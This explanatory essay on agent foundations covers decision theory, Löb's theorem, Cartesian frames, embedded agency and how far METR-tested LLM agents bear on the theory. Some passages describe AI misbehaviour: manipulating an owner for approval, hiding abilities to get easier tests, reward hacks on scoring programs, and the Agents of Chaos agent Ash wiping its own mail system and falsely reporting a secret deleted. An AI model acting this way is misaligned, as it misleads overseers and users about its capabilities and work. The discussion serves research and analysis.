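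Being good at prediction can even be a disadvantage. In another of Slepnev's games, a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this. The agent does, so the best it can do is write 1.

### Choosing as if one had not yet thought

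An updateless agent has to set aside what it has learned when it chooses a policy. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. Alice then loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice hides even a low card, because that is the best policy given what she knew before she saw it.

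This is straightforward when an agent learns by observing. A Bayesian's beliefs are always the prior conditioned on the observations so far, so Alice can go back to the prior, in which both cards have probability 1/2. Now suppose the card is high if the googolth digit of pi is odd, and Alice has somehow worked out that it is even. She learned this by thinking, so to be updateless she would have to choose as she would have before the calculation.

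But if Alice is a logical inductor, she has no suitable prior to go back to, because her current prices are not her first day's prices conditioned on the theorems she has seen since. She could use her prices from some earlier day, but there is no good rule for picking the day. If it is too recent, she already knows the digit, and if it is too early, she may not yet know how Bob's program works, or even that the probabilities of odd and even should add up to 1. She learned all of this by thinking, and she needs to keep some of it to choose a sensible policy.

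There are also many more policies than actions. A robot with two possible actions only has to compare those two after it makes an observation. If it could have made any of 100 observations, it had 2¹⁰⁰ policies to choose from beforehand, or about a million trillion trillion. Under updateless decision theory, the agent's earlier self has this larger task, even though it knew less and may have had less computing power. The earlier self must also foresee every situation, since a robot that has never thought of cats can't have a policy for meeting one.

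The infra-Bayesian agents of Aryal and colleagues choose whole policies, in environments that may respond to the policy, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does. These agents consider few enough policies to evaluate each one at every step. After each observation, they record the value of the outcomes it ruled out. Nobody has a way to keep a comparable record of what an agent rules out by thinking.

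### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust a reasoner like itself. Suppose the cleaning robot acts only when PA proves that the action won't damage the floor, and wants to hand the job to a smarter robot that follows the same rule. It can't check all the new robot's actions in advance, because a robot whose every action it could predict would be no smarter than itself. It has to trust the new robot in general terms, much as someone planning a drive to a new city chooses the route without planning each movement of the steering wheel.

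The natural argument that the new robot's actions will be safe assumes that it will act only if PA proves the action safe, and that whatever PA proves is true. For each action, the second assumption has the form □P → P, where P is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. If we added a rule that let the robot prove □P → P for every P in its own system, it could prove everything, including that flooding the room is safe.

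Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent that relies on proofs can show that its successor's logic is consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. For example, an agent that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "everything PA proves is true" can approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that also uses the added axiom. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms can therefore approve ten generations of successors, each with a weaker logic than the last. The same limit applies to an agent's trust in its own later self.

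The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists three conditions on provability that the proof of Löb's theorem needs: if PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable; if an implication and its first part are provable, so is its second part; and PA can prove both of these facts in the form the argument requires. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the usual formal theories of knowledge and belief, including those behind most game-theoretic models of agents, meet conditions of the same kind. These theories become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency while keeping a reasonable account of human-like knowledge.

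Trusting without a reason causes a different problem. Suppose the robot has to press a button, and any day will do. Each morning it trusts that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job for later. Because it reasons the same way every day, it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox.

### What probabilities restore

Relying on probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the obstacle, even though a robot that does so doesn't need to prove that its successor is always right and might be satisfied with 99%. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties carry over to early attempts to combine probability with logic. Logical inductors do better because, in the long run, they come to trust their own later probabilities, at least approximately.

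But this trust covers only the later beliefs of the same inductor, and a successor may use a different program or have different goals. Even with the same program and goals, trusting a later self's beliefs isn't enough to trust its choices. If the inductor later estimates that taking the $10 note would bring nothing, and the robot always takes the $5 note, the robot never tests that estimate.

Theories that do cover a smarter successor's choices require it to achieve less. According to Demski and Garrabrant, existing results apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. A satisficer that needs at least $5 can trust a successor to get it, but neither has any reason to prefer $10.

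## Can the line between agent and environment be kept as an approximation?

A thermometer changes the temperature it measures. Suppose a thermometer starts at 20 °C and has the same heat capacity as a gram of water. In a 100-litre bath at 60 °C, it cools the water by 0.0004 degrees, too little to notice. In a thimble with 4 grams of water at 60 °C, it reads 52 °C. People need to be careful when measuring such small amounts of water, but they can still treat thermometers and water as separate things.

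A defender of dualistic agents can similarly argue that every model isolates some system from the rest of the world, and never perfectly. AIXI's formula is wrong about a robot that can mop its own power strip or drop an anvil on itself, but most robots do neither most of the time. On this view, researchers should keep the line between agent and environment and find out when using it leads to errors.

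### What the line is good for

Even critics of the line between agent and environment see its appeal. Demski and Garrabrant feel that AIXI gives them a real understanding of how Alexei works, and they want a theory that does the same for Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that a clean separation is enough for a single agent learning from rewards, and objects to it only when the environment may contain similar agents.

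Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, assumes a line between agent and environment, and its algorithms often work well. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that many of them don't depend on where the line is. For example, a program that learns to play Atari games usually shrinks each picture of the screen first. The program will learn the same thing whether we count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player.

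The theorems about these algorithms are less robust to where the line is drawn. Suppose a learner faces two situations, A and B, equally often. Its only action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, but it can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that blurs the two is part of the environment, there is only one situation, with a random reward. The prediction is then right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the blurring is part of the agent, the prediction is off by 0.5 in each situation. This lowers the theorem's guarantee by 2√0.25 = 1, to −0.5, even though rewards are never negative. Jiang proves a different guarantee, which is 0.5 wherever the line is drawn.

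This supports keeping the line between agent and environment, but Jiang moves the line only along a single chain of computation, from the screen to the action. In that setup, the environment affects the player only through the screen.

### Sorting agents by what they value

Cartesian world models keep the line and use it to classify agents. They describe the world with environment states e, observations o, internal states i and actions a. Four maps connect these at each step:

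$$e'\sim\text{execute}(e,a),\quad o\sim\text{observe}(e',a),\quad i'\sim\text{orient}(o,i),\quad a'=\text{decide}(i')$$

An agent's utility can depend on any of the four. A robot that wants a clean floor values environment states, most of the agents with a delusion box valued observations, and a robot that only wants to twitch values actions.

An agent can also choose a whole decision rule (the "decide" map) instead of one action at a time. Suppose a robot wants its owner's approval. If it looks for the action that will get the most approval, it may try to persuade its owner that it is conscious and deserves a reward. If it looks for the decision rule its owner would rate most highly, a rule that openly manipulates the owner is a poor choice, because the owner would give it a low rating. But the robot might still choose a rule that only looks safe.

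The researchers who proposed these models concede that the line between agent and environment exists only in the model, and that they don't know what an agent would do when it found this out. People kept acting after they learned that they consist of atoms, so the researchers expect an AI to stay competent, but they say its goal might change. If it came to think of itself as the whole universe, a goal about its own decision rule would become a goal about the state of the universe. It might also come to see becoming a different type of agent as one of its possible actions.

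The questions people ask a machine also depend on how it answers, so a machine that wants to score well has a reason to hide its abilities and get easier questions. Behaviour also rarely reveals what an agent values. A thermostat might value a sensor reading or the internal state that always goes with that reading, and it would act the same either way. So rewarding good behaviour can't guarantee that training produces the intended type of agent.

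### Letting the line move

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, treat the line as one of many ways to divide up the same world. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W,$$

where A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's set of options, and the function gives the world that results from each pair. An ordinary boundary lists the atoms inside the agent. A frame, as *Boundaries vs Frames* explains, instead separates the agent's possible states from those of everything else.

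Suppose the cleaning robot has one program that steers it to the kitchen or the hall, and another that lowers or raises its brush. This gives four possible worlds. In the first frame, the agent is the steering program and the brush program is part of its environment:

| | Brush down | Brush up |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to kitchen** | In kitchen, brush down | In kitchen, brush up |
| **Go to hall** | In hall, brush down | In hall, brush up |

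In the second frame, the agent is the whole robot. It has four options, one for each world, and its environment has only one state, so the table has four rows and one column.

In a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines what an agent controls. It can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds in which the fact is true, and prevent it if some row contains only worlds in which it is false. It controls the fact if it can do both. The kitchen gets cleaned only if the robot goes there with its brush down, so the two agents compare as follows:

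| Fact | Steering program | Whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in the kitchen | Controls it | Controls it |
| The brush is down | Can neither ensure nor prevent it | Controls it |
| The kitchen gets cleaned | Can prevent it but not ensure it | Controls it |

Both frames describe the same world but draw the line in different places. Garrabrant and his co-authors call it externalizing when a choice moves from the agent to the environment, and internalizing when it moves the other way. An agent can also make a commitment, which deletes rows from the table. If the robot commits to staying out of the hall, only the kitchen row is left in the first table.

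We can also define an agent as able to observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. The steering program can't observe whether the brush is down, because it has no option such as "go to the kitchen if the brush is down and to the hall if it is up". If we add this option and its reverse, the program can observe this.

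Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as its environment has at least one state. Suppose the robot could both control and observe whether it is in the kitchen. It would then have an option that puts it in the hall if it is in the kitchen, and in the kitchen if it isn't, which is impossible. The whole robot controls both its position and its brush, so it can observe neither.

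Frames can even include worlds in which the agent never acts. Suppose we add a column for a power cut that keeps the robot in its dock all day. Every row has the same entry in that column, so the steering program no longer controls whether the robot is in the kitchen. But the program can still ensure that the robot goes there unless the power is off.

A frame can also leave out detail. If we record only whether the kitchen gets cleaned, three of the whole robot's four options have the same result and count as one. But if the kitchen floor is wet, lowering the brush there may ruin the motor. The best act in a simplified description may not be the best in a fuller one, which Savage called the problem of small worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues expect frames to help with this problem because frames relate descriptions of the same choice at different levels of detail.

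Their theory doesn't say which frame to use, and it assumes that the agent can freely choose any of its options. In the five-and-ten problem, the robot struggled to work out what would happen if it took the $10 note, but a frame takes that outcome as given. The theory also has no probabilities over environments yet, and no account of logical uncertainty.

### Is the choice of line arbitrary?

Whether something is an agent may depend on the frame of reference. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions for agency and argues that each one requires an arbitrary choice.

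- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of them or as part of their surroundings.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be acting. But a formal test for the source of an action can give different answers depending on which causal variables are in the model.
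- **A goal.** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C as wanting exactly that, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that turns inputs into actions is adaptive if any change in the actions counts. It isn't if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is philosophical, with neither an exact definition of a frame nor a proof. They also leave open how to choose a good frame, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

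Their conclusion undermines the line less than it may seem to. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but whether two cars collide does not. Similarly, we can count a robot's battery as part of the robot or part of its environment, but a flat battery will stop the robot's program either way. A model that puts the battery in the environment has to allow for the program being stopped.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to drawing the line between software and hardware. A program does nothing until some machine runs it, so Bennett thinks that treating the program as a mind repeats Descartes's mistake, and calls this computational dualism. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ the world in which it pursues its goals, then its success depends on

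$$f_3(f_2(f_1)),$$

and a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone is not objective.

Bennett's main example is AIXI, which favours environments with short programs. Which programs are short depends on the universal computer U. The choice of U matters little for prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but it can matter much more for an agent that acts. Suppose the shortest programs on some U describe worlds in which turning left brings endless punishment. An AIXI that uses this U may never turn left and so never find out that doing so is harmless. Bennett cites a result of this kind by Leike and Hutter, who concluded that it undermines all of AIXI's existing optimality properties.

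Bennett's alternative describes the agent and its surroundings in a single vocabulary of facts. A policy is a statement in that vocabulary that limits what the agent does. Of the policies that fit the agent's experience, Bennett favours the weakest, meaning the one compatible with the most possibilities, over the one with the shortest description. If all tasks are equally likely, this choice gives the best chance of getting a new task right, and in Bennett's experiments weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. But real tasks are not equally likely, and someone still has to choose the vocabulary, which could cover a single computer or a whole room.

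The objection is right about programs considered apart from any machine. It is weaker when an engineer tests the robot and its computer together, because the interpreter is then part of the agent.

### When the approximation holds

The line can be exact even for an agent that is part of its world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove this for agents in grids like the Game of Life. Let Θ be the cells that store the agent's internal state, X the cells that serve as its inputs, and bᵏ(Θ) the surrounding cells that can affect Θ within k steps. If

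$$b^k(\Theta)=X$$

for some k, the agent is equivalent to a policy that receives observations from a separate environment and sends actions back. In other words, everything that affects the agent's internal state must come in through its inputs.

This condition is hard to meet. A patch of 10 by 10 cells has 44 cells around it, and each can affect the patch on the next step. If we model four of them as the agent's camera and ignore the rest, anything that reaches the other 40 can change the agent's memory without passing through the camera. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of eating a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how a person thinks as well as what they see.

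No physical robot meets the condition exactly, but it suggests that a dualistic model is a good approximation when little crosses the line, in either direction, except through the channels in the model. In Soares's game with the box of prizes, the agent gave off heat while thinking, and that heat crossed the line outside the model's channels.

Four conditions commonly break the approximation, and a more careful model can deal with some of them.

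| Condition | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A knock bends the camera or corrupts the memory | Let the state of the world change what the agent sees and what its actions do |
| Self-modification | The robot installs a new planning program | Predict its later actions from the new program |
| Shared hardware | One processor does the planning and drives the wheels, so long planning makes the robot slow to brake | Include thinking time in the model of each action |
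| Copies | Another robot runs the same program | Treat the program as the agent, instead of one robot |

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that damage is a matter of degree. A real robot's sensors, policy and motors are all part of the world, so the world can change any of them. Designers of simulated agents usually protect the policy but can expose the sensors and motors, for example by making an agent's eyesight worsen unless it finds some resource. Exposing these parts is enough as long as damage affects only the agent's senses and movements. If a knock changes how the robot chooses, the model must also describe the robot's program as something the world can alter. Shared hardware can create the same need, for example when a language model's tools can reach the files that control it.

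Copies are different because their choices can match the agent's without any physical influence crossing the line. Two robots in sealed rooms will make the same move if they run the same program in the same situation. The test must therefore count correlations as well as causes. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent may think it controls both copies or only one, depending on where it draws the line around "itself".

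Choosing a frame means taking a side in the dispute between causal and updateless decision theory. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the agent is one robot, the copy's move is part of the environment. The frame is then the usual two-by-two payoff table, in which defecting is better in each column. If the agent is the program that both robots run, the table has only one column, with a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better.

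The comparison with thermometers also has a limit, because a thermometer doesn't seek out the cases where the approximation fails. An agent looks for whatever raises its score, and that may be a leak that its designers left out of the model. Bird and Layzell's search algorithm found such a leak when it turned a circuit board into a radio. Suppose one sequence of movements in a million jams the robot's dust counter at its highest reading. A robot that moves at random will almost never jam it, but one that is good at finding high scores may do so every day. A line that holds up in tests on a weak agent may therefore fail for a stronger one in the same flat.

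## Do today's AI agents show that the theory is unnecessary?

People cope with all three of the robot's difficulties without a formal theory, and many AI agents now have similar abilities. A typical agent is built around a large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Other software carries out the commands that the model produces. The agent can guess whether 8,051 is prime, or write a short program to check. The model's training text includes descriptions of cats, so a cat in the flat need not confuse the agent. Its makers produced these abilities through training, without using logical inductors, reflective oracles or infra-Bayesianism.

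The success of today's agents is a good objection to the view that nobody can build a capable agent until the theory is finished. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted the theory for safety, so we still need to know how well these agents cope with logical uncertainty, conceptual uncertainty and embedding, and whether that is enough to make them safe.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of AI agents' competence is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually much longer than the agent takes. METR gives each agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates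 its success rate to the human times. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, as Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought this too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

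In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats figures from The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the way METR estimates human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a horizon of 40 hours into 17 or 92. The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and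 found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents do less well on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models some of its staff's tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the institute's standard for employees.

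METR's update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are good evidence that agents can act under logical uncertainty, because a week of debugging requires constantly guessing what code will do and deciding whether it is worth running. The results are weaker evidence about new concepts, because METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so somebody has already chosen the concepts. Designing a useful test is closer to the robot's trouble with the cat, since it requires deciding what is worth measuring. But the models' failure to design useful tests may have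 a simpler cause, which is that developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers and find it much harder to train them on problems where success is vague.

METR's staff also have to check for reward hacks in these tasks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly. The scoring program is part of the agent's environment, and some agents find ways to exploit it, much as Ring and Orseau's agents used the delusion box.

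### Confidence in mathematical claims

Beyond solving problems, an agent needs to judge how likely its answers are to be right, and theories of logical uncertainty are about this second ability. Researchers can measure it directly. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to each of a thousand mathematical claims, about 900 should be true.

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3, an early language model, to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions. Its confidence remained moderately well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic question. Calibration was much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from early 2025, about two-fifths of them mathematical. The leading models of the time answered fewer than one in seven correctly but usually expressed high confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the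 exam's makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and any model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it failed them. Both results are also too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026.

An engineer can take such measurements without any theory and use them to correct a model's confidence on similar questions. This works less well for conjectures that nobody will settle for years, because there are no answers to score against. To trust the model on these conjectures, we need a reason to think its good calibration on settled questions carries over. Garrabrant and colleagues proved something of this kind for logical inductors, but their result holds only in the long run, and nobody has yet shown that a language model meets their criterion.

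### A line inside the agent

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how most language-model agents work. A learned model predicts text, and a separate program, the runtime, turns its text into actions. On each turn:

1. The runtime gives the model a prompt with the user's goal, a description of the available tools, and what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search or a piece of code.
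3. The runtime carries out the command and adds the result to the next prompt.
4. The cycle repeats until the runtime's conditions for stopping are met or the task is done.

The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between the model and the runtime, not the line between agent and world in AIXI's formula. The model and the runtime are both parts of the agent and run on computers in the world. An agent with the cut could have an accurate picture of its own hardware, and removing the cut would not necessarily stop an agent from treating itself as outside its environment.

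Separating the model from the runtime has practical benefits. Human writing contains the results of much trial and error, so a model trained on it can already break many tasks into sensible steps. The runtime can pass calculations to reliable programs instead of relying on the model to predict the answers. Developers can also log every command, block dangerous ones and limit what the agent can access, without retraining the model.

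*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* traces several weaknesses to the same design. Everything the model knows about the runtime passes through text, so small changes to the format of a prompt can change what the agent does. A model may therefore look less capable than it is until someone improves the software around it, which makes the effects of an update hard to predict. The reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its output. A model that has learned mostly from records of other people's actions may misjudge what it can do with its own tools or how to recover from a mistake. The paper argues for this last point but doesn't measure it.

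Designers can move control to either side of the cut:

| Design | Who or what controls the actions | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | People, who ask the system for advice or checks | It can't act on its own | Bad or persuasive advice can still do harm |
| Cartesian agent | The model and the runtime together | It is quick to build and easy to monitor | It depends on details of the runtime, and its errors build up over long tasks |
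| Integrated agent | Mostly the learned system | It may adapt better to the results of its actions | People find it harder to inspect or restrain |

Developers increasingly train models on the results of whole sequences of actions, so models are taking over decisions that the runtime used to make, such as when to stop or try again. According to the paper, this is likely to continue and to make agents more robust but harder to oversee.

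### An agent that wiped its own mail system

An agent can often access its runtime's files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents with this kind of access. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and an email account, and could run commands and edit its operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

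One researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that there was a secret, and the researcher asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then deleted the mail set-up on its own machine, lost access to its email, and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, where the owner could see it. The owner had to reinstall the mail system by hand.

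Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a classic AI puzzle about how to represent what an action changes and what it leaves alone. It also resembles a robot mopping its own power strip, because Ash disabled equipment it needed. Ash's report about the result was also false.

One case shows very little, though. Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not estimate how often such failures happen. The researcher deliberately pressured the agent and confirmed the reset. OpenClaw was at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents did well in other tests, for example by refusing to help fake an email. A new employee who didn't know where the company's emails were stored might have made Ash's mistake, and nobody would conclude that the employee needed a theory of embedded agency. The case disproves the claim that these agents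 always understand how their actions affect their own equipment, but it gives no reason to think that a formal theory would have helped more than a delete function.

### Building an agent and understanding one

The usual reply to the objection is that the theory is for understanding, predicting and checking agents that training has already produced. Levine uses a delivery drone to illustrate that people lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" that they can apply to a trained system. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, so its safety depends on its goal. Its safety also depends on its beliefs, because a drone with a wrong map may put the pizza down on a motorway. People need the definitions to check either.

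Better testing can't replace those definitions. Levine imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. It passes its tests, then gives a mathematician a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one they wanted. The makers had defined success badly, and more tests based on the same definition would not have revealed this. Reading a model's written reasoning also has limits, because that reasoning may not be what caused the output, and Levine reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

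This reply shows that we need definitions and methods, but not that they will come from the theories of ideal agents in the earlier sections. They might come from experiments on trained models, the way much of biology came from experiments on living things. To support the formal approach, its defenders need results that apply to systems built without the theory in mind.

### What robust behaviour reveals

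Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that if an agent keeps making good decisions when its environment changes, an observer can work out a causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions.

Suppose that rain often brings mud into the flat, and that the cleaning robot has to choose between its mop and its brush before it sets out. The mop earns 1 point if there is mud and the brush earns 1 point if there isn't. We want to know the probability p that the robot gives to mud on a rainy day. We tell the robot that it is raining and that, with probability q, someone will tip mud on the floor. The probability of mud is then q + (1 − q)p, and the robot should take the mop if this is above 1/2. We repeat the question with larger and larger values of q. If the robot switches from the brush to the mop at q = 0.2, then

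$$0.2+0.8\,p=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.375.$$

We have found the robot's probability without looking at its program. We can find out whether it expects rain to make a difference by asking the same question about dry days. Other changes show which remaining variables are causes and which are effects.

If an agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, then for almost all such problems an observer can recover the whole causal model from its choices, including what causes what and how probable each effect is. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the observer recovers an approximate model, and the errors shrink to zero as the shortfall does. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can choose well after these changes.

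The theorem has a restrictive assumption. If D is the agent's decision and U its utility, then

$$\mathrm{Desc}(D)\cap\mathrm{Anc}(U)=\varnothing,$$

where Desc(D) is the set of variables that the decision affects and Anc(U) is the set of variables that affect the utility. The decision can affect the utility directly, but it can't do so by changing something in the environment. Choosing the mop doesn't bring in any mud, so the example qualifies. Actual cleaning does not, if the robot's utility depends on how clean the floor is afterwards, and neither does mopping the power strip. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a capable agent must understand that it is part of the world. It also starts from a fixed list of variables, so it doesn't cover agents that need new concepts.

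In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If such an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, an observer can work out approximately how the surroundings respond to each action. But this agent sees the complete state of its surroundings and is still outside them.

Both sides can use these theorems. A critic can point out that any training method that produces a robust agent also produces the equivalent of a causal model, without anyone designing one. A defender can reply that people know this only because of a theorem, which also gives them a way to extract the model. The model may still be hard to find inside the agent, since the theorem only shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information. The theorem may not apply to today's agents, because an agent that behaves differently when someone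 reformats its prompt is not very robust.

### Momentum or fitness?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a more general doubt in September 2018. Ngo thought that agent foundations depended on "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* quotes Ngo's description of this as the view that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is simply mass times velocity, but evolutionary fitness has no such formula because it depends on an organism's whole body and everything around it. If intelligence is like fitness, a short theory of ideal agents may describe any real agent poorly, however rigorous its proofs.

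One answer compares the field to early astronomy. People who expected the planets to follow a simple rule were wrong about circles, but their successors found the right rule, while those who thought the planets too complicated for any rule had nothing to work on. Ngo replied that planets turned out to be unusually simple, and that experiments will probably teach us more than elegant equations about what makes people happy or companies succeed.

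The comparison with fitness also suggests how a theory of agents could be useful. Biologists can't calculate a bacterium's fitness from its genes, but if they measure that a strain has a 1% advantage per generation, they can predict that it will grow from 0.1% to 50% of the population in about 700 generations. A theory of agents could likewise take some messy quantities as given and derive what follows from them. It would be more modest than a theory that defines ideal reasoning from scratch.

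The argument resumed in 2025, when Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* described the field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, since it studies something real but almost entirely by mathematical and philosophical methods. Altair found it hard to think of an experiment that would help with the current work. An anonymous critic replied that for every mathematical model that captures a real phenomenon, vastly more look similar but fail, and only evidence can distinguish them. People and language models are both available to study. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the critic saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI.

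Another reader listed ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's about simultaneity and Turing's about computation. The critic answered that scientists had to test and correct such ideas before they could rely on them. Altair had also cited Turing as someone who studied computation to build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing was solving a problem in pure logic and that the practical use came later. If they are right, Turing's work shows that abstract theory can turn out to be useful, but not that people can produce useful theory on demand.

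Altair accepted that the theory must eventually be tested against evidence. But after more than three years of work, Altair did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, and thought it might take a few more years to get one. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, considered it an open question whether agents are like computation, which has a compact theory, or like ecosystems and other complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest.

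In a comment on Altair's post, Ngo has since endorsed something very close to the realism that the 2018 essay criticised, and said that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo calls the principles of agency "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can improve technical work on AI. This view gives a large role to observing real societies, rather than returning to deriving everything from AIXI. Levine, writing in 2026, thinks that making AI safe requires new mathematics, and suggests that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems. These are the views of a few people with a strong interest in the subject, and may not be typical of AI researchers.

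The discussion of Altair's post gave one concrete answer to the critic's demand that the theory connect with current systems. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, had predicted that language models without special training would be fairly good at Solomonoff's task of predicting the output of randomly chosen programs. Wyeth reported that an experiment seemed to support this, but called the connection with Solomonoff's theory very loose. The experiment was also about prediction, where the theory was already strongest.
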